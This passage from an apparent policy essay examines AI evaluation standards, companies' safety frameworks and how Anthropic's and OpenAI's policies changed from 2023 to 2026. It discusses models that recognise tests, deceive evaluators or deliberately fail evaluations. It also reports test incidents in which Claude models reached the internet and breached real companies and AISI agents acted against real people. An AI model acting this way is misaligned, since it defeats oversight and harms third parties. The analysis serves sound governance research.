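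The testing outline of 2025 drew a different objection from the Frontier Model Forum (2025), which thought that one framework could not serve every kind of AI. NIST had described the planned text as an overarching framework that would help people design suitable tests for particular systems. The Forum gave the example of a program that diagnoses pneumonia from X-rays. Requirements for that program are fairly easy to write because testers know what will go in and what should come out, but they know neither for a general-purpose model. The Forum asked for a separate appendix on such models and for clarity about whether the standard would cover conformity assessment.

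AI 800-2 is narrower and more practical, covering only benchmarks that a computer can run and grade. In early 2026, nearly three years after the first proposals for standards, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices even for these benchmarks as "only beginning to emerge". Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) offered researchers' findings on how reliably agents perform.

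NIST moved further from common tests in August 2026, when it announced a draft method for assembling evaluations to suit an organisation's own needs in *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026). ANSI, which coordinates voluntary standards in the US, contrasts this method with "one-size-fits-all tests" in *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026).

Common tests did not disappear, however. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that in July 2026 NIST started a programme that evaluates models on data their developers have not seen. The programme began with models that handle images as well as text, so it was not mainly a check for dangerous capabilities. But it resembles the confidential government tests that the Ada Lovelace Institute had suggested.

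### The most detailed advice covers the easiest tests

The international network's document gives the clearest instructions of the ten texts. Before choosing a benchmark, evaluators should define precisely what they want to measure and explain why the benchmark measures it. They should read some of the questions, check whether leading models already score too high for the results to be useful, and consider whether the questions have leaked. If a language model grades the answers, they should compare a sample of its grades with human grades.

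The network also has a good answer to a problem that had troubled Anthropic, whose model Claude performed oddly when testers prompted every model the same way. The network separates how a model produces answers from how testers grade them. Testers should always grade every model the same way, but they may prompt models differently if the aim is to find out the best each can do, provided they record every change and its effect.

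But the document excludes red teaming, agents, expert assessment and uplift studies, and it does not cover how to interpret a result. The exclusions include most of the methods that testers used in 2023 to look for dangerous capabilities. For some of them the document refers readers to other guidance, and it says that future publications may address these areas. It focuses on automated tests because new evaluators are likely to run those first, which is reasonable. It also warns that automation can draw testers towards whatever a machine can score. Standards could become skewed in a similar way if committees write the most detailed rules for the methods that are easiest to describe.

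### When the law enforces a company's own promises

American states have mostly relied on frameworks, the documents in which AI companies explain how they will identify and control severe risks. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that covers their thresholds for dangerous capabilities and their use of outside evaluators. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) notes that the state can fine a company up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but that what counts as a violation is legally unclear.

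This gives companies a reason to promise little. A developer that writes "we will repeat our tests every three months" breaks its promise if it misses a date, but a promise to "test as appropriate" is hard to break.

New York came closer to regulating the tests. The version of the RAISE Act that legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to record specific tests in enough detail for a third party to repeat them. It also barred the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December, after agreeing to amendments that replaced much of this with text close to California's.

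SB 813, as introduced, would instead have let California's attorney general approve private organisations to certify developers, and a certificate would have helped a developer defend itself in some lawsuits. Each organisation would have written its own requirements. Gruetzemacher and colleagues had feared in 2023 that developers would pick the least demanding evaluator. To prevent this, the bill relied on the state to review each organisation's plan, which would have required officials who could recognise a weak one.

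### What did companies write when they could choose?

The best evidence on what developers promise when they choose the wording is an assessment by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI. The team used 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, to score 12 companies' frameworks published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. A framework scores 0% on a criterion if it does not mention the matter and 100% if it meets the highest standard. One or two researchers gave the first scores, two others checked them, and the team published its reasons for all 780 scores.

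The median company scored 18%. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. A company that copied the best passage from its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall did not depend on new science. Some of the criteria bear directly on evaluation:

| What the framework should contain | Highest score | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation that matches realistic attackers | OpenAI, 90% | Five companies scored 0% |
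| How often to repeat evaluations | Anthropic, 100% | Seven scored 10% or less |
| A binding commitment to stop if safeguards fall short | Four companies, 50% | Most scored 25% or less |
| A promise not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings | None | All 12 scored 0% |

The frameworks were weakest on quantitative standards. Eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and many used phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without defining "meaningful". OpenAI did better: a model would cross its threshold for AI self-improvement by helping produce a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024. No company gave a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks.

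A company that copied the best passages would have scored 75% on governance but only 39% on risk analysis, which includes setting thresholds and deciding how much risk to accept. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing AI risk may still be under development.

These scores need some caution because they record whether a commitment exists, so a company could earn a good mark for a threshold that is far too high. They also compare a young industry with much older ones, and SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, which came third. Another index gave Meta 5%, while this one gave it 21%. The ranking is therefore uncertain, but the finding that many commitments are vague is much better supported, because the team published the wording behind each score.

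A company can remove a specific numerical threshold that it controls, as one case in the assessment shows. An early draft of xAI's framework contained thresholds for particular capabilities. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded them on cyber evaluations. In August it published the final framework without the thresholds. Stelling and colleagues do not establish why xAI removed them, but no outside body had to approve the change.

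### What would an Illinois auditor compare an evaluation with?

From 2028, auditors in Illinois will have to judge AI developers each year. They will have nothing as settled as the accounting standards that others write for financial auditors.

The simplest way to audit a developer is against its own framework. An auditor can check whether the company ran the tests it promised, on the right version of the model and before release. This works well for specific promises, such as the Korean company Naver's promise to evaluate its models every three months or whenever their performance increases sixfold. It works badly for terms like "meaningful uplift", because an auditor cannot show that a company missed a target if the company never defined it.

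Published guidance could fill part of the gap. Suppose a developer shows an auditor a biology benchmark, a hacking test for agents, and a laboratory trial in which 20 novices used the model and 20 did not. For the benchmark, the auditor can ask for evidence of each step the international network lists. The hacking test and the trial need different sources. For the trial, RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) covers uplift studies from design to documentation, but as its title indicates, its advice is not yet a settled standard.

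The European glossary would also help, because it mentions statistical power, the chance that a study detects an effect of a given size. Suppose 10% of novices succeed without the model. The trial needs about 62 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 30% at the usual 5% significance level, so the developer's 20 are too few. It needs about 690 in each group to detect a rise to 15%.

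An auditor can do that calculation, but none of the ten texts specifies how large a rise matters. If a rise from 10% to 15% would be dangerous, even the trial by Hong and colleagues, with 153 people, was far too small to detect it. Setting the threshold means deciding how much danger the public should accept, and an auditor paid by the developer is badly placed to decide that. A regulator could set the smallest effect that a study must be able to detect, without prescribing the study itself.

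Auditors may otherwise judge a developer's testing by what other developers do. They would then notice a company that tests much less than its rivals, but if every company ran trials with only 20 people, they would have no reason to object.

### Could companies share the same thresholds?

*Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) proposes a common set of measures for all the frameworks. Pistillo, who works at Apollo Research, would have bodies such as ISO or NIST list "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Companies would adopt the list by reference and commit to precautions when a model acquires particular skills on it. Outsiders could then compare companies, which is difficult while each defines its own levels.

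He also wants companies to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough in a particular setting. If testers found that a model had a listed skill, the company would have to explain why the model was still under control.

Pistillo considers the objection that experts do not understand AI capabilities well enough to agree on such a list, and that it would be out of date after the three years ISO usually takes to finish a standard. He answers that experts could start with the parts they agree on, through a quicker body such as the Frontier Model Forum, and leave formal standards for later. ISO and IEC have already adopted one test this way, a measure of server energy efficiency that an industry consortium developed.

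Barnett and Thiergart had argued that nobody could rigorously show that milder abilities always appear before dangerous ones. Pistillo avoids part of this problem by counting only skills without which the dangerous act is impossible. But someone still has to show that a given skill is indispensable, and a model might cause the same harm without it. The list would also specify which skills to test for, but not how thoroughly to test for them. An auditor could use it to catch a developer that had never tested for an important skill, but would still have to judge whether a test that found nothing was good enough.

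## What would a standard written in 2023 have locked in or missed?

No government wrote a dangerous capability test into a binding standard in 2023, so there is no direct evidence of whether one would have stayed adequate. But a few companies wrote tests, thresholds and testing intervals into their own policies that year. They could revise these policies far more easily than a committee can revise a standard, and their revisions are the best available guide to what an early standard would have locked in.

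### Anthropic's exam for self-replication

The most detailed of these policies was version 1.0 of Anthropic's (2023) Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which took effect on 19 September. ARC Evals, the team that had tested GPT-4, helped write it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*.

Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. It placed Claude 2 at ASL-2, the level for models that show early signs of dangerous capabilities but do not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or showed early signs of being able to replicate by itself. Anthropic promised to protect such a model against theft by criminals and terrorists, and not to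 deploy it until expert red teamers had failed to get seriously dangerous help from it. It planned to define ASL-4 later.

The policy set a concrete test for self-replication, made up of five tasks that were each supposed to take a human expert two to eight hours. Four involved attacking or tampering with computer systems, and the fifth was an ordinary programming job. The model got ten tries at each task, each with up to about $1,000 of computing, and passed the task if it succeeded once. If it passed at least half the tasks, it had reached the threshold.

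The bar of one success in ten tries was set low to raise the alarm early. Anthropic reasoned that somebody could probably improve a model that succeeds 10% of the time until it succeeded much more often. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of success on each try at every task, and the tries are independent. Its chance of passing a given task is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%, and its chance of passing at least three of the five is about 77%. With only one try per task, its chance of passing at least three would be below 1%.

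Anthropic also committed to testing after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better training methods, and at least every three months. It aimed to set the threshold low enough to leave a sixfold margin in effective compute before real danger, so a model that narrowly missed the threshold would still be inside the margin at the next test. If a model reached the threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause training.

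The policy gave no measurements to support the figure of six. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) similarly complained that the policy's definition of catastrophe cited thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage without justifying either number. Kasirzadeh treated the whole policy as a measuring instrument that uses test results as a proxy for a risk nobody can observe, and asked whether different assessors would assign the same model the same level.

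There was no published test for biological weapons. Anthropic was still working out with biosecurity experts which attacks to consider, and reported disagreements about every layer of the problem, including which capabilities mattered and how much extra risk was meaningful. A committee that copied only finished tests from this policy would have covered autonomy and left out biology. Yet when Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025, the deployment rules mainly concerned chemical and biological weapons.

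### What happened to the tests and triggers

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a log of the changes since 2023, with reasons for most of them. For the last change, the table uses the reason given in the policy's introduction.

| In version 1.0 | What replaced it | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Passing half the autonomy tasks triggers ASL-3 safeguards | October 2024: reaching a similar level triggers more tests and faster preparation | Abilities at that level no longer seemed to need ASL-3 safeguards |
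| The policy specifies the tests | October 2024: staff argue from all the evidence that a model is far enough from a threshold | Fixed tests can miss new risks or be too cautious, and the best tests change often |
| Tests at least every three months | October 2024: every six months | Teams were testing often at the expense of testing thoroughly |
| A sixfold safety margin | October 2024: informal estimates of future improvement | Evaluation science was "not currently mature enough" for a precise margin |
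| Anthropic defines tests for the next level before training models at the current one | March 2025: no such promise | Dangerous capabilities do not come in neat levels |
| Anthropic pauses whenever its safeguards are not ready | February 2026: Anthropic promises delay only in certain competitive situations | If one company paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace |

Most of the exam lasted about 13 months. Anthropic explicitly blamed the immaturity of evaluation science for only one of the 2024 changes, dropping the sixfold margin. Its other reasons that year were more about speed and practicality. For instance, it said its most accurate tests changed too often for the board of directors to approve them in advance. This is quite strong evidence that a standard would have locked in outdated tests, because a board can meet within days and a standards committee usually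 takes years.

Anthropic also found its own rules hard to follow. In an October 2024 review that remains on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) listed four shortfalls. It finished its latest tests three days late. It replaced the placeholder autonomy tasks without first updating the policy, although the policy arguably required it to do so. Some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The tests in one area were not designed to show the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed at most minimal risk.

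The missing elicitation matters more than the late tests, which are trivial. By late 2024, asking a model to reason step by step was a well-known technique, yet Anthropic, one of the most safety-conscious developers, still left it out of some of its tests. An outside auditor with a simple checklist could have caught this. The missing margin is a different kind of failure. Anthropic said its techniques could not give confident predictions of this sort, so a regulator enforcing version 1.0 would have demanded a number that nobody knew how to produce.

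Evaluation science had a larger part in the 2026 rewrite. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that some models had clearly approached its thresholds, but that it could not tell whether they had crossed them, because the science was not developed enough to give "dispositive answers". Biology was its main example. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. Anthropic had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, and the results were ambiguous, partly because more powerful models had come out by the time it ended.

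Anthropic gave two further reasons, neither of which concerned measurement. The political climate had turned against regulation, and some of the safeguards it expected to need at higher levels were probably beyond any single company. Immature tests alone therefore do not explain why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The uncertainty weakened its case for asking others to act, but even with perfect tests, it would still have had rivals who had made no such promise.

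Describing a capability instead of naming a test did not solve the problem. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model would cross the AI research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Anthropic had to clarify this within six weeks, because readers could take it to mean either faster AI progress or more productive researchers. It revised the threshold again in July. Under version 3.4, a model would not cross the threshold if overall progress stayed steady, even if progress would have been far slower without AI. Anthropic conceded in that version that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

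Some of the 2023 policy worked, however. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and answers. A rough rule with a consequence attached seems to have made the company build safeguards it might otherwise have postponed. This is Anthropic's account of its own policy, but the safeguards exist, and other developers have adopted similar ones.

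### OpenAI's scale from Low to Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, published on 18 December 2023, begins by admitting that the scientific study of catastrophic AI risks "has fallen far short of where we need to be". According to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI would test its models at least every time effective compute doubled, after training them further to bring out dangerous capabilities. It would then rate each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four categories, including cybersecurity and persuasion.

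Defining the risk levels without specifying the tests made the framework easier to maintain, and OpenAI still uses the terms High and Critical. But the risk categories changed within 16 months. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It no longer tracks persuasion, although Altman had named the power to manipulate people as one of the capabilities he would use to decide who needed a licence.

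OpenAI also made its promises partly dependent on its competitors, as Anthropic later did. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

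### Three standards that a committee could have written

A public standard would have been harder to revise than either company's policy. To see what difference this makes, suppose a committee had written one of three standards from the texts of 2023. The standards are invented, and so is everything below about how they would have performed.

The *test list* uses Anthropic's five autonomy tasks and pass mark, and forbids releasing any model that passes three of the five. The *compute threshold* applies to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and requires one evaluation before release, like ARC's evaluation of GPT-4. The *process text* turns the four safety standards in section 4 of *Frontier AI Regulation* into duties, from risk assessment to monitoring after release.

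The actual proposals for a test list and a compute threshold came with qualifications. Anthropic included instructions on elicitation and a procedure for replacing the tasks, and Anderljung and colleagues suggested compute only as a first way to identify models that deserved attention. But a legislature under pressure might well have kept the threshold and dropped the qualifications.

The table sets each standard against four things that happened later.

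| Later development | Test list | Compute threshold | Process text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains made after training | Misses them if the tools and budget stay fixed | Misses them, because the only evaluation is over | Catches some, through repeat assessments every three months |
| Models that recognise tests | Makes the problem worse, because published tasks are easy to recognise | Still covers the right models, but the one evaluation can mislead | Requires attention to deception, with no method for finding it |
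| Use inside the company before release | Misses it | Misses it | Catches part of it, through tests during training |
| Harm done during testing | Could cause some, because the tasks need internet access | Does nothing about it | Treats isolated test environments as a goal |

### When would the test list have raised the alarm?

A rough calculation suggests the test list would have started blocking releases around October 2024. On METR's curve, with the slope b set to 1, a model with a 50% time horizon of about 27 minutes succeeds at 10% of four-hour tasks. It would have about a 77% chance of passing three of Anthropic's five tasks. GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes in March 2023. If horizons then doubled every seven months, models would have reached 27 minutes after about 19 months.

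The real date could easily have been later. A model that fails a task once tends to fail it again in the same way, so ten tries raise its chance of success less than ten independent tries would. Anthropic's tasks also differed from METR's. But the calculation shows the kind of error that the list would have locked in. In the same month, Anthropic decided that abilities at this level did not justify ASL-3 safeguards after all. The list would have forbidden the release of models for abilities that its own inventors no longer considered dangerous, and it would not have covered biology.

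That mistake errs on the side of caution, and some people would accept it. Tightening security a few months early is a modest burden if the alternative is not tightening it at all. A ban on release is a much greater burden, and companies would have spent the time lobbying against the test. The tasks would also have needed maintenance. One used a particular open-source language model from 2023, and another depended on the format of Anthropic's API, so somebody would have had to rewrite them while keeping the difficulty the same.

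### What a compute threshold can and cannot do

Training computation has one great advantage over any test of capability, which is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. It is roughly the number of chips, times the operations that each performs per second, times the share of that speed achieved in practice, times the number of seconds. Suppose a company has 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations a second and run at 40% of full speed. It will reach 10^26 operations after

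10^26 / (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days.

A regulator can check these figures against purchase records and electricity bills. They do not depend on anyone's skill at writing prompts, and a model cannot lower them by deliberately underperforming. Of the three standards, this one would have most reliably determined who had duties.

But the compute threshold measures only the computation used in training, not how dangerous a model is. Anderljung and colleagues wanted regulators to consider other features over time, because better data and new algorithms can produce a leading model with less computation. They also left open whether highly capable models would keep needing so many resources. The threshold would have missed what reasoning models gain by working longer on an answer, as well as the gains from better prompts and tools that Davidson and colleagues reviewed.

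A fixed threshold can also cover too many models. The chairs of the European code of practice feared that the EU's lower threshold of 10^25 would soon do so. A regulator can raise the threshold, but each increase would exempt models as powerful as ones that previously seemed to need regulation.

Requiring only one evaluation would have been the more serious weakness. A developer would have tested the version that existed just before release, using the elicitation methods available then, and passed or failed on that result alone. Anthropic's 2023 policy handled this better. It used the amount of computation mainly to decide when to test again, which doesn't require claiming that any particular amount is dangerous.

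### Gains made after training

The requirements on process would have worked best as models improved later. Anderljung and colleagues wanted developers to watch how customers built on their models and to follow publications about new techniques. Besides the light assessment every three months, they wanted developers to run one before any large update. They also wanted developers to stay legally and technically able to withdraw a model quickly, which could mean not publishing its weights until that seemed safe.

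The three-month interval might have become a problem if a committee had made it binding. Anthropic tried that interval and gave it up because frequent tests were displacing thorough ones. The comparison isn't exact, since Anthropic was running full assessments and the white paper called for light ones. But a light assessment can miss an ability that only careful elicitation brings out, so a developer could have complied every quarter and learned very little. A better rule might have required thorough tests after significant changes to the model, and required them at fixed intervals only as a backstop.

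Neither Anthropic's margin nor its interval dealt fully with sudden gains. A new technique equivalent to a fivefold increase in computation would have used up nearly all of the sixfold margin on its own. Anthropic knew about this risk and planned to stop selling a deployed model to new customers if testers had underestimated the model. Kasirzadeh recommended a larger margin for higher levels. That would help, but nobody could have said how much larger it should be.

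Kasirzadeh also raised the possibility that several models, each below a threshold, could exceed it together. For example, an attacker could use one developer's model for planning and another's for writing code. All three standards would have missed this because they test models one at a time. A committee could have required tests of combinations in 2023, but the number of combinations is enormous, and no developer controls the other developers' models.

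### Deception and internal use

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues wanted assessments of whether a model could deceive evaluators about its capabilities in order to escape control. Anthropic warned that year that an ASL-4 model might be aware enough to hide its abilities under some kinds of testing. A committee working from either source could have mentioned the hazard years before evaluation awareness became a practical problem for testers.

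A standard written in 2023 could not have said what to do about a model that deceives its evaluators. The white paper called evaluating controllability an open area of research, and the problem was still open in February 2026. Anthropic then expected to be able to argue that its models would not carry out serious sabotage, but declined to guarantee it for a technology that could increasingly "detect and manipulate testing". A duty to look for deception would still have been useful, because a developer that must report on the question has to assign someone to it. Under a standard that only listed tests, a model that recognised a test and deliberately failed it would have been cleared for release.

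Use inside the company is a simpler problem, and the committee could have done more about it. A developer's staff and its own software agents may work with a model for months before its public release. The test list and the compute threshold both regulate release, so they would have applied only after most of that work was over, and by then the model might have helped write the code for its successor.

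In section 4 of the white paper, Anderljung and colleagues call for tests during training and immediately afterwards, so someone would have looked at the model before its internal use was far advanced. But the restrictions that follow from the results mostly concern deployment. They discuss internal use explicitly in an earlier passage about licences, where they give a reason to license development too: trials and internal use blur the line between development and deployment. A committee that copied only section 4 would have left out that passage.

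Anthropic's policies show how such a rule could look. Version 1.0 required the company to log all internal use of ASL-3 models for at least 30 days and to monitor the logs for unexpected model actions. Anthropic now includes some internal models in its regular risk reports, at a minimum those that do large-scale research without human involvement. It must publish its analysis within 30 days of deciding that a model qualifies. Few public proposals in 2023 required any such disclosure, though a month is a long time for a fast system working unsupervised.

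### When the test did the harm

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models, during testing, reached the internet and entered real companies' systems without authorisation, according to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) attributes the incidents to misconfigured evaluations, the earliest from April. In a separate case, agents in one of the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests acted against real people.

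In 2023 people usually worried that a dangerous capability test might be too weak to find anything. When ARC's researchers tested GPT-4, a person carried out the model's commands in the browser, so the model could hardly have attacked a company without that person noticing. By 2026 models were capable and independent enough that a mistake in setting up a test could harm people who had nothing to do with it.

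To find out what an attacker could do with a model, testers remove its safeguards, give it tools and encourage it to persist. More thorough elicitation therefore makes the experiments more dangerous, so a rule that requires it should also require stronger containment. None of the three standards links elicitation to containment in this way.

Putting Anthropic's 2023 test list into a standard might have made testing more dangerous. Anthropic specified that the model should work on an internet-connected machine in all five tasks, some of which needed the connection. This was reasonable for models that failed at most of what they tried. But a standard with the same requirement would have forced every developer to either give much stronger models internet access or break the rule to test safely.

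Anderljung and colleagues had listed safety among the qualities evaluations should acquire, and mentioned isolated or simulated environments "as necessary to avoid real-world harm". The process text would therefore have covered the right hazard three years early, but it is doubtful that it would have prevented the incidents. The word "misconfigured" implies that the testers meant to keep the models away from real systems and failed, and a company in that position would have complied with the text on paper.

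A more useful clause would have required someone other than the test's designers to try to escape the test environment before the model was placed in it, and a person or program to monitor the connection during the test. Security teams already tested their own networks this way, so the clause would not have depended on discoveries made after 2023. The white paper also called for channels to report incidents, but only for deployed models. Extending those channels to incidents during testing, with a deadline for reporting, might have warned other testers sooner. This too is conjecture, because a company can report only what it has noticed.

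Three disclosed incidents at one developer cannot show how common such failures are. A company that monitors its tests closely will find more failures than one that doesn't, so ranking developers by the number they disclose would be a mistake.

### What did it cost to have no standard?

Without a common test, the developers' own measures cannot show precisely how much more dangerous models became between 2023 and 2026. Anthropic replaced its autonomy tasks within about a year, and its new tests were probably better. But if a company reports that a model passed 40% of one set of tasks and its successor passed 70% of another, readers cannot tell whether the successor is more capable or its tasks were easier. The companies' scales also differ. A High rating from OpenAI and an ASL-3 classification from Anthropic both mean that a model needs stronger safeguards, but neither company designed its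 scale to be converted into the other's.

A standard could have reduced this problem without fixing a pass mark. Developers might have run a small common set of tasks on every new model and published the scores, while using any newer tests they liked to decide on safeguards. The tasks would eventually have become too easy, but until then the scores would have formed a continuous record. Anthropic's five tasks would have been too few, because a score could only move in steps of 20 percentage points.

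The other drawback is that a company can withdraw a voluntary promise. As late as May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), counts such company frameworks among the foundations of the later laws in California, New York and the EU. Nine months after the May 2025 version took effect, Anthropic limited its promise of delay to cases where it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, or where it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that the risk is contained. Anthropic has since added that it remains free to pause in other cases and would strongly consider doing so.

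A binding standard would have removed part of the reason for this retreat. Anthropic feared that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would go ahead, and a rule for all developers would have stopped at least those within its reach. Anthropic itself thinks that third parties should ultimately decide whether each developer's case for safety is adequate. But a national rule does not bind developers abroad, and the political climate that discouraged new laws could also have led a legislature to repeal an existing one.

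The rule would also have been hard to enforce if it had required a pause once a model could seriously help a novice make a biological weapon. By 2026, quick tests could no longer rule out that Anthropic's models had this ability, and laboratory trials could not confirm it. Anthropic chose to treat the doubtful cases as if its models had crossed the line. Another company with the same evidence could have carried on, and a regulator would have struggled to prove it wrong.

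A committee could have settled in advance who bears the burden of such doubt, by writing that an inconclusive result counts as reaching the threshold until the developer shows otherwise. This is close to what Kasirzadeh recommended for the higher safety levels. Choosing that rule requires a judgement about how much delay to accept in order to reduce risk, which a committee could have made in 2023 without better tests. However, the rule would have caused long delays, because the doubt about biology lasted for more than a year and a developer had no quick way to resolve it.

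Softer commitments have had some effect. Anthropic now publishes goals and grades itself on them, in place of its firmer promises. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that in October the company completed an automated system for finding ways around its biological safeguards, almost three months ahead of schedule. Anthropic had chosen the goal, the deadline and how to judge success. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, does not seem to think this is enough. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which proposes principles for legislation, says that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".
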